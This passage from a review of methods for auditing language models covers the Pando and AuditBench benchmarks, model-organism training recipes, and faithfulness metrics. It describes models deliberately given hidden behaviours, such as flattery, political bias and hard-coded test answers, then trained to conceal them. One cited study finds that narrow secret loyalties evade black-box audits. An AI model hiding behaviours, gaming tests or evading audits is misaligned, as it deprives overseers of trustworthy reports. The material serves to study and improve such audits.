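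Relevance patching improved accuracy by 4.7 points over the baseline without explanations. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing stayed within two points of the baseline. Relevance patching had its largest advantage, about ten points, when evidence was limited to three labelled cars.

GPT-5.1 did not extract everything from the ten decisions, so part of this gain may come from helping it to reason. Zhong and colleagues also ran a program that samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions and predicts by a vote among the rest. Without access to the models' internals, it reached 77.1% on models that give no explanation and 78.5% on those that give unfaithful ones, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching on the latter. The program was designed for rules that are decision trees, but a bank's auditor would not know that the rule had this form. It was clearly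 worse at identifying fields, with an F1 of 68.0% on models without explanations, so relevance patching supplied information that the program lacked.

### Rules too complex for ten examples

At depth 1, nearly every agent predicted more than 90% of decisions correctly. At depth 4, all the agents scored between 57% and 61%, little better than chance. Looking up the most similar of the ten cars and copying its answer scored 59.0%, as good as most of the tools.

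A tree of depth 4 has 15 questions and 16 possible endings. Ten cars can reach at most ten of those endings, so the agent never observes at least six. The tools could still find relevant fields. Relevance patching had an F1 of 56.7% at this depth, compared with 34.0% for the baseline. Its agent was usually right about the fields it named (81% precision), but it found fewer than half of the fields in the rule. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses postcode at all may find the tools more useful than the accuracy suggests.

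The averages also don't show how much a single audit can vary. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran the relevance-patching agent five times on each of two car models. It found the depth-1 rule every time, but on a depth-3 model the accuracy of its five rules ranged from 47% to 87%. One of these rules used only miles per gallon, while another approved a car when an odd number of three conditions held. None was the full rule, which uses miles per gallon, interior and horsepower. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of tools is fairly stable because it averages over hundreds of models, but a bank would have only one model to audit and should repeat the audit several times.

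### Why gradients helped and feature descriptions did not

Zhong and colleagues show the tools' outputs on a used white BMW for one model that buys only used cars. Relevance patching gives the highest score to condition (7.85), followed by price (6.82) and year (4.80). The logit lens mostly returns versions of "yes", an answer the agent already knows. The SAE features with the largest influence on the answer have descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". When the researchers kept only features about relevant topics, the list included one for condition, but also others for BMW products, vehicle safety and car models. An agent could not tell from this list which feature affected the decision.

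They tested how general this was by analysing each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields across 80 car models. They measured how much of the variation in scores was explained by which field was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether that field was in the model's rule. For relevance patching, the field's identity explained 3.4% and its role in the rule a further 55.5%. For the logit lens, the figures were 46.8% and 2.3%. Its scores mainly reflected how common each field name is as a word, regardless of what the model had learned to do with it. The plain gradient was in between, with 5.3% and 19.0%. SAE features chosen by gradient were not biased towards particular fields, but the rule explained less than 1% of the variation in their scores.

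Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the internal tools detect what the input is about, whereas gradients reflect what the model does with it. The SAEs may have done poorly for other reasons too. They were made for the original Gemma model, so they may have no direction for a rule added later. The analysis also counts a feature only if its written description mentions the field, so it would miss a useful feature with a poor description. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning to keep the models closer to the original did not significantly help the SAEs.

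Pando also suits attribution methods unusually well, because every rule concerns fields named in the input and a method only has to add up the scores of a few words. A loan model might instead infer from several remarks that an applicant is about to retire, though none of the remarks would stand out. Zhong and colleagues therefore trust the negative results more, reasoning that a tool that fails in such a favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That argument is weaker for SAEs if the recent fine-tuning put them at a disadvantage they would not have on a real model.

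The researchers also had a coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve these results. In 25.5 hours it tested 78 versions and raised accuracy on car models from 80.7% to 82.7%, a gain within the margin of error. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones based on SAEs and attention, and found no new source of information.

### AuditBench and behaviours that have to be found

In Pando, every input triggers the planted rule, and the agent knows that the rule depends on some of the ten fields. A bank investigating a chatbot usually doesn't know which topic to ask about, and *AuditBench* tests this harder kind of search. Some of its 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, another leans towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a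 third presents a list of hard-coded answers as a complete solution to an impossible programming problem.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. These models then had to play PRISM-4.

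Many of these models described their planted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using two methods. The first used only example replies that did not reveal it. The second also used replies that did, as examples of what to avoid, and made the models harder to audit. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to reveal them gives 56 models.

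The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. It investigated every model 16 times in each configuration. A language model judged whether any of the agent's ten guesses captured the planted behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three simple tools let the agent prefill the target's replies, give the target raw text to continue without any chat format, or have it write the user's next message. These tools made almost no difference on their own. In "scaffolded" versions of the tools, a second language model writes 20 or 100 prompts at a time, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. These versions raised the success rate to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with prefilling.

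When a model trained to praise Anthropic's researchers writes user messages, they tend to come from users who say they work at Anthropic. The agent can then pretend to be such a user and compare the replies. With this tool, it discovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the internal tools helped.

Internal tools did less well overall. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles helped on some of the easier models, as did one form of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to make admissions more likely. Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated them.

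SAEs had one notable success, on a model that argues against AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance and regulation. But it found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion, and the researchers had chosen the SAE's filter settings using 12 models that included this one.

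The comparison between black-box and internal tools is also uneven. Each call to a scaffolded tool can test up to 100 new prompts, and the agent can suggest their topics. The SAE, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools always return readings from the same 50 prompts. If none of these prompts relates to Anthropic, the activations may contain no sign of the favouritism. The results show which of these tools, as built, helped the agent most, but not how much an SAE would add if the agent could choose its inputs.

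### From a tool's evidence to a correct report

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They detected it by testing tools without an agent and finding that the ones that did well did not necessarily help the agent. In one test, they gave all of a tool's outputs to Claude Haiku 4.5 at once and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether individual outputs revealed it or pointed in the right direction.

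One reason is that the agent hardly used them. It never called the plain text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version reliably uncovered behaviours on document-trained models that the agent found in only about 15% of runs. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also draw the agent away from a better approach. Petri, an automated auditor that conducts conversations from prepared scenarios, supplied summaries of 50 suspicious conversations per model. Agents that read them sent about a third as many test messages of their own, and half of these agents used their messages to check ideas suggested by Petri, such as self-preservation. Compared with chat alone, Petri raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users' mistakes, but lowered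 it from 60 to 37 on the model that withholds help when animals might suffer. Overall, Petri lowered the success rate to 30.9%.

The agent did not always reach the right hypothesis, even when it had seen relevant evidence. On the model that hard-codes answers, the SAE identified features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then gave the model general coding questions and puzzles, but did not check whether its solutions worked beyond the listed tests. Someone who already knows the planted behaviour can see the connection at once, just as Jonas and Kording could recognise the chip's clock among their signals. A test whose judge knows the behaviour therefore makes a tool look more useful than it would be to an auditor, who does not know it.

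The gap also means that a tool's output may contain useful information even if one agent performs poorly with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might call the tools more often and draw better conclusions from their output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the advantage of scaffolding to shrink as agents improve.

### Checking the answer key

An agent can find a planted behaviour only if the model shows it often enough. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test, with thresholds set in advance, to 13 models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of suitable situations, and its rate had to exceed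 the original model's by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, and those that failed included the models for flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia.

These results do not transfer directly to the larger Llama models, but they show why testers should measure each planted behaviour before marking an agent wrong for missing it. A behaviour could fail the second requirement because the original model already behaved that way. If the original model also flatters users, for example, "flatters users" describes the target accurately but gives little information about what the tester planted.

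The key can also omit behaviours that training created by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues searched their first set of audit transcripts for such side effects and found that some models finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models that had received the stronger training against admissions. An agent that correctly reported this behaviour would have been marked wrong because the key did not include it. The behaviour arose because an average of 11.2% of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

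### Exact rules and varied behaviours

Pando's answer key is more precise. Each of the 90 predictions is right or wrong, and testers can find which fields matter by changing one at a time and checking whether the model's answer changes. An agent that finds three of the four fields gets partial credit. Testers can therefore measure differences of a few points between tools, but only for yes-or-no rules about ten named fields in a model with two billion parameters.

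AuditBench covers behaviours that a company might worry about, in a much larger model and in open conversation. Its scoring is looser, because one correct guess out of ten counts as full success and a language model judges whether a guess is close enough. An agent that always included "flatters the user" and "promotes itself" in its list would score on some models without investigating them. As a negative control, a tester can run the agent on the original Llama and count how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours. Subtracting that rate from the agent's success rate would show how much of the success depends on the planted behaviour.

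Off-the-shelf SAEs and the logit lens added little in both benchmarks. The best tools differed between the two, partly because the tasks were different. A gradient shows which part of an input influenced the answer, which helps once the auditor has an input that triggers the behaviour. In AuditBench the main difficulty is finding such an input, and tools that try many prompts are good at that. But these tools can also fail when the trigger is narrow enough. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

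## Whether the way a behaviour is planted changes the result

A tool's score may depend on how the tester planted the behaviour. Suppose two testers each build a loan model that rejects most applicants from the north. One fine-tunes a finished model only on such rejections, and the other scatters them through the model's ordinary training data. The two models may behave alike in conversation, yet a tool that reads activations might find the rule in the first and miss it in the second. The tool's score would then be a poor guide to how well it finds a bias that a bank's model picked up without anyone planting it. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training in AuditBench but did not match how strongly the variants showed each behaviour, so a variant could be easier to audit simply because its behaviour was stronger.

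### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single topic can change a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with between one and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some had trained on bad medical or financial advice, and others gave hints about a secret word. The researchers read each one in three steps:

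1. They ran the organism and the original model on 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations in the middle layer from the organism's and averaged the result over all texts. Call this average difference δ.
3. They translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which words the model predicted next. They also added δ to the organism's activations while it wrote.

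For an organism trained on false facts about cakes, the words included "culinary". With δ added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a cake-baking method. Given these readings and allowed five questions, an auditing agent based on GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of organisms. Without the readings, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

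Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in the cake set is about baking, so a model can predict the next word slightly better if it leans towards baking from the start. Nothing in the training penalises it for leaning the same way on other text. To test this, they removed the lean by replacing one part of the organism's activations with the original model's:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_organism, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

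P picks out the part of the activations that lies along δ. If δ pointed along the first of the activation numbers, the swap would restore only that number to its original value. After the swap, all three tested models predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the lean helps only on the training topic. For the third, the effect on web text was no larger than that of comparison swaps.

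Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so success on these organisms may not carry over to a behaviour that arose during broad training. Diluting the planted documents with ordinary text also weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten planted documents weakened them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the smallest Llama model adopted the false facts less fully when the data were diluted, so a tool may find less in a diluted organism because the model has learned less of what was planted.

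### Seven recipes for one behaviour

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms. To separate the effect of the training recipe from the effect of the behaviour's strength, they adjusted the training until organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They used two models with about one billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about military matters.

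Testers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on conversations or invented documents, as in AuditBench. Preference training, here by direct preference optimisation (DPO), is less common. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For the Italian-food organisms, the two answers had the same meaning except that the preferred one mentioned Italian food. The researchers used each kind of data (conversations, documents and preference pairs) alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six recipes.

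The seventh recipe, integrated training, has no separate planting step. OLMo's developers published the data for its preference-training stage, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat that stage with about 1.2% of the 378,301 pairs rewritten to favour Italian food. By contrast, one of the post-hoc Italian-food organisms was trained on only 224 documents.

The researchers applied four tools to the difference between each organism and the model it came from: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform the activations. They also asked a language model to guess each organism's planted behaviour from samples of its ordinary answers. The language model did moderately well on the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so the researchers left all the document-trained submarine organisms out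 of the main comparison.

### Equal behaviour, unequal readings

The table shows the logit-lens results for two behaviours in OLMo. "Shown" is the percentage of answers to relevant prompts that contained the behaviour. "Lens" is the total probability, in per cent, that the logit lens gave to words related to the behaviour. The table uses the last two of OLMo's 16 layers.

| Recipe | Italian food: shown | Italian food: lens, layer before last | Submarines: shown | Submarines: lens, layer before last | Submarines: lens, last layer |
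|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 11.5 | 0.27 | 80.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 12.9 | 1.9 | 77.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Preference pairs alone | 14.5 | 0.11 | 74.9 | 10.1 | 20.8 |
| Conversations, mixed | 9.2 | 0.009 | 76.6 | 0.75 | 16.2 |
| Conversations alone | 11.3 | 0.010 | 75.2 | 0.33 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed | 14.0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Documents alone | 11.5 | 0.018 | – | – | – |

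In the last layer, the submarine organism trained only on conversations scored 20 times as high as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, it had the lowest score of the five. The same recipe also produced one of the Italian food organisms that were hardest to read. A tester who used only one recipe and one layer could have concluded that the logit lens works very well or hardly at all, depending on which they chose.

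The submarine results are stronger evidence than the Italian-food results. Italian food appeared in at most 14.5% of relevant answers, compared with 3% for the original OLMo, so the Italian-food organisms would fail the thresholds that Kane and colleagues set for a planted behaviour. The lens scores are also small enough for noise to matter. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise by scoring organisms for behaviours they did not have. In a middle layer, the integrated Italian-food organism scored highest of the seven, at 2.4%, but Italian-food scores at that layer were no higher than the noise.

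Scores from the other tools also varied. In the first version of the paper, which covered 54 organisms, the highest score for a given behaviour and tool was between 1.2 and 20.4 times the lowest, excluding scores within the noise. Integrated organisms nearly always had the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering, but no recipe consistently had the highest.

Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracles' performance less reliably than Minder and colleagues' results suggest. In the first version, oracles did worse on the mixed organisms in four comparisons and better in two. One possible reason is that matching the strength of the behaviour partly undoes the dilution. The mixed preference-trained cake organism needed 13,504 examples, half of them about cakes, to match one trained on 2,688 examples, all about cakes, so it saw more than twice as much cake data.

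In the same experiments, submarine organisms trained on newly invented examples were consistently harder to read than those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets. Switching from OLMo to Gemma left the ranking of recipes similar in two of four comparisons and changed it substantially in the other two. Shuffling the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between recipes are not just chance. But the researchers tried shuffling only with the cake behaviour, which the tools rarely found under any recipe, so the scores had little room to vary.

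### Passing a behaviour from one model to another

A tester can also plant a behaviour through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students this way. They always used a different base model from the teacher's, because students that share a base with their teacher can pick up its preferences even from unrelated data.

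They again matched the strength of the behaviour, and the students were generally much harder to read than organisms with the behaviour planted directly. Minder and colleagues' explanation would fit this result. A student learns from all of its teacher's answers to questions about food, and only about one in eight of these favours Italian food. Its training data therefore share the theme of food in general, so a constant lean towards Italian food would help it less.

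Some students learned from teachers that had no special training and were only instructed to show the behaviour. The researchers left this instruction out of the students' data. Activation oracles did particularly well on these students. However, some of these students also showed the behaviour in unrelated conversations, and an investigator without any tools could identify it from their ordinary answers. The oracles' high scores may therefore have little to do with how the behaviour is stored.

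### When a more natural organism is easier to read

Wang and colleagues found that realistic organisms were in some cases easier to read, although one might expect them to be harder if crude training leaves obvious traces. They took 80 of Pando's car-buying models and planted the same rules again, using preference training instead of ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The released models had kept only 85.7% of the original Gemma's score for conversation, and a language model could often tell their written reasoning from Gemma's. Retraining repaired much of this damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

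One model's rule depended mainly on the car's brand. The auditing agent saw the same ten decisions before and after the model was retrained, and only the words from the logit lens changed. With the released model, the agent proposed a rule based only on price in four of five runs and predicted 56% of new decisions correctly. With the retrained model, it proposed a rule based on both brand and price in four of five runs and predicted between 74% and 77% correctly. In the cases where a BMW led to a "no", the average rank of the word "BMW" in the lens's output improved from about 23 to about 8. The logit lens's poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to how the organisms were trained.

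Among the released models, those with better general abilities were easier to audit with almost every tool, but this was because their planted rules tended to be simpler. Some decision trees with several questions reduce to a single one, such as whether the car is used. A simple rule is easier to guess, and planting it does less damage to the model's abilities. An agent that saw only the ten decisions and had no contact with the model also did better on the more capable models, whose abilities could not have helped it. The correlations disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for the simplicity of the rule. Comparing each model with a retrained version that has the same rule prevents differences between rules from distorting the result.

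They also re-examined 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, this time applying the logit lens directly to each organism's activations without subtracting the original model's. Scores tended to be higher for organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The integrated submarine organism, whose last-layer score was the lowest in its group when they used differences, now had the highest. But these scores are tiny, less than 0.1% of the probability, and Szablewski and colleagues found that such direct readings were within the noise.

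Crude training may make it easiest to compare two models, but a single model may be easiest to read when training has left its other abilities intact. This pattern does not hold for every behaviour. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B and obtained 163 model organisms that showed them reliably. Among organisms biased by patients' race, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with more medical knowledge. Among organisms biased by gender, it revealed less of the bias in those that were better at conversation.

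### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

An explanation can also fail within a single model when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the networks' internal representations, for example by keeping only the main directions in which they varied. The simplified networks closely matched the originals on familiar kinds of input but diverged on new kinds, so a check on familiar inputs alone would have missed the difference. In some cases the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, but in others it did better than the original.

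*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers on one artificial classification task, and the networks followed different rules on unfamiliar inputs. Networks whose attention formed hierarchical patterns on familiar inputs usually followed a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar ones, even when disabling those patterns showed that the rule did not depend on them. The patterns therefore helped to predict behaviour without being the mechanism behind it. The researchers needed hundreds of comparable networks to find this link, so a bank with only one model would not know whether the link held for that model.

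### Varying the recipe and reporting the spread

Szablewski and colleagues still recommend testing tools on organisms, but they advise using organisms made in many different ways, matching them on how strongly they show the behaviour, reporting that strength, and treating no single organism's result as meaningful. For the submarine organisms, a tester would report that the last-layer score ranged from 3.4% to 68.7%. The average of 23.7% alone would be misleading, because four of the five organisms scored below it.

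There is less agreement about which recipes to include. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding general chat data unless there is another reason for it. In all six of their comparisons, adding this data made the organism's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, partly because the organism copied the data's style. With one dataset, 11.1% of the organism's reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The two recommendations may suit different organisms, since Wang and colleagues' medical organisms had almost no readable traces for added data to remove.

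Wang and colleagues prefer to plant the behaviour by preference training and then move the weights part of the way back to the original model's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted.

The organism is unchanged at q = 1 and loses the planted behaviour at q = 0. In one organism biased by patients' age, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, but at 0.6 and below it fell under the threshold the researchers had set. At intermediate values of q, a tester can recover some of the original model's abilities with little loss of the planted behaviour.

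None of these recipes reproduces how behaviours arise unintentionally. Integrated training affects only one late stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder to detect, though they have not tested this. Their models are also much smaller than those companies deploy, and their three behaviours are simpler than deception or a hidden loyalty. They also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because only one of twelve organisms scored above the noise on unrelated prompts.

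A wide spread of scores is therefore easier to interpret than a narrow one. If a tool's score changes twentyfold between two organisms that behave alike, a tester has no basis for expecting either score on the bank's model. If the tool scores high for every recipe, its success doesn't depend on one tester's choices, but it may still work only on planted structure.

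## Tests used on real models when no answer is known

Nobody planted a rule in the bank's own model, so a tester has no known correct explanation to compare against. The tester can only work out what would follow if an explanation were right, then check whether it does. For example, if the model rejected an applicant because of high debts, lowering the debts should change the decision. A wrong explanation also passes this test if it implies the same result.

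### Removing the features that an explanation names

The simplest check deletes the named features and runs the model again. Let s(x) be the model's score for its decision, here the probability of rejection, and let R be the set of features that the explanation names. If x∖R is the application without those features and x_R is the application with only those features, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

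sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R).

Comprehensiveness should be high if the decision depended on the named features, and sufficiency should be low if those features are enough to produce the decision. When the explanation is a ranking, the tester can remove the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and average the drops.

A wrong explanation can pass a removal test because removing a feature creates an input unlike those the model was trained on. For example, an explanation that names the date of birth could pass just because the model was not trained on any applications without one.

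ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, removes the top-ranked features from all the training data and trains a new model on the rest. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, a drop in its accuracy suggests that the missing features carried information. But the new model is not the one being explained, so ROAR tests an explanation against the data more than against the original model. For example, if income and postcode carry the same information and a bank's model uses only the postcode, an explanation that names the postcode is right. The retrained model will use income instead, however, and its accuracy will hardly change. An explanation that wrongly names both fields will cause a larger drop and look better.

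### When two reasonable criteria disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a loan model gives a 0.9 probability of rejection if an applicant has either both a low income and high debts, or both a short credit history and a missed payment. Otherwise the probability is 0.1. One applicant has all four problems.

| Explanation | Score with only the named features | Score without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
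|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| High debts and short history | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first explanation scores higher on sufficiency because it gives one complete reason for rejection, while the second scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing half of each reason invalidates both. The model contains no randomness and both scores are exact, so better measurement would not resolve the disagreement.

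Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can disagree about which attribution is best. One of them is infidelity, the average squared difference between the score change an attribution predicts and the actual change. In their example, each criterion ranks a different one of three candidate attributions first. The model's score is 20, and removing each of four features separately lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with exactly those values has an infidelity of zero, but it ranks last on sufficiency because its top two features on their own produce a score of only 1.

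They argue that the criteria disagree because an explanation such as "debts and income" could mean either that the decision depended on these features or that they were enough to produce it. The tester has to choose, and the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

One case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting either unlisted factor would have lowered the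 score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case. But when either of two factors is enough for a penalty, both score zero, a flaw that Hesse and colleagues acknowledge in *FunnyBirds*. Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to compare applicants with someone just above the approval threshold, but leave open how a notice should treat joint effects.

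### Intervening on components: the indirect-object circuit

A tester can also intervene on a network's internal components. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. According to the summary in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), "S-inhibition" heads suppress the name that occurs twice, and "name-mover" heads produce the other one.

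The GPT-2 behaviour tested here falls between planted rules and unexplained models, because the model learned it from ordinary text but researchers have worked out part of the mechanism, largely through interchange interventions (also called activation patching). *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) repeated the procedure with pairs of prompts that differ only in their names. Transferring the output of a single layer 9 head from one prompt to the other moved the model's preference by 1.02 times the difference between the two prompts. Transferring the output of one layer 10 head moved it by −0.54 times that difference, so that head pushed the model away from the correct answer.

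The 2022 study judged its circuit by three criteria: faithfulness (the circuit behaves like the full model), completeness (it leaves out nothing that matters) and minimality (it includes nothing unnecessary). The results supported the circuit but also revealed gaps. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) demonstrates that the faithfulness score depends heavily on how the tester disables the rest of the network. For example, the published circuit is a set of connections between heads, but its discoverers tested it by disabling whole heads. A wrong circuit can pass under one method and fail under another. Geng and colleagues found that, on networks with known circuits, the worse of two circuits sometimes gets the higher score.

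### Why a circuit found by people is a fallible answer key

Researchers often use such circuits to grade automated methods. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that chooses its own experiments and describes what each component of a circuit does. They compared its descriptions with those written by human experts in six published analyses, including two of the indirect-object task. The agent's descriptions came fairly close to the experts', but a closer look revealed three problems with the comparison.

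First, the human labels can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token (roughly, a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that described the head accurately could have lost marks.

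Published answers may also be in the agent's training data. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Finally, comparing conclusions is a poor way to assess how the agent reached them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments did about as well as the agent. Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with the same described function are interchangeable, which does not require a human answer key.

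GPT-2's reported success rate on the indirect-object task depends on how success is scored. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, whereas Munigety reports 100% because the only criterion in that study is whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John", which it can do while ranking a third word above both.

### Features that respond to a name but hardly affect the answer

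Munigety's study has five stages on this task: stating hypotheses in advance, finding features, testing their causal effect, varying the prompts and using the features as monitors. The features came from an SAE trained on 2,000 prompts with 16 names. Each name had at least one feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name. Many researchers would have labelled one of these features "Mary is the indirect object" without testing it further.

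Removing a feature selective for one name lowered that name's lead over the other name by about 0.7 on prompts where it was the answer. The usual lead was about 3.7, so the model still answered correctly. Even with 15 features removed at once, it was right on 98% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the network can reach it in other ways. The 98% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so most of the removed features had little to do with the answer on any one prompt.

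The most selective features were also not the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, yet removing it lowered the lead by only 0.34. For "Jane", the ratio was 19, and removing the feature lowered the lead by 1.16. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about one time in eleven with ten features. The study gives clear examples in which selectivity was a poor guide to influence, but it does not establish that more selective features tend to have smaller effects.

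### How MIB scores circuits and concepts

The indirect-object task is one of four in *MIB*, the benchmark for comparing methods on language models. The others are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Four of the benchmark's five models are public: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a small network trained to follow a known circuit for the indirect-object task.

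The first of its two tracks scores circuits. Let m be the lead of the correct answer over the wrong one, N the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with every component replaced by its activations from a contrasting input. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the fully replaced model scores "Mary" 4 points below "John", and the circuit scores "Mary" 2 points above "John". Then f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If the circuit instead scores "Mary" 6 points above "John", f = 1.25, because the circuit leaves out components that reduce this margin, such as the head in layer 10.

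Whether an f of 1.25 is better than an f of 1 depends on what the tester wants, so *MIB* uses two scores, both calculated over circuits of many sizes. CPR is the average of f and rewards circuits that perform the task well. CMD is the average distance between f and 1 and rewards circuits that behave like the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for one method on Gemma-2. Such circuits perform the task well but misrepresent how strongly the model prefers the answer.

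The table shows some of the benchmark's original results. The known-circuit score measures how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others, as in *InterpBench*.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
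| Edge attribution patching, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Edge attribution patching, replacing with a contrasting input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
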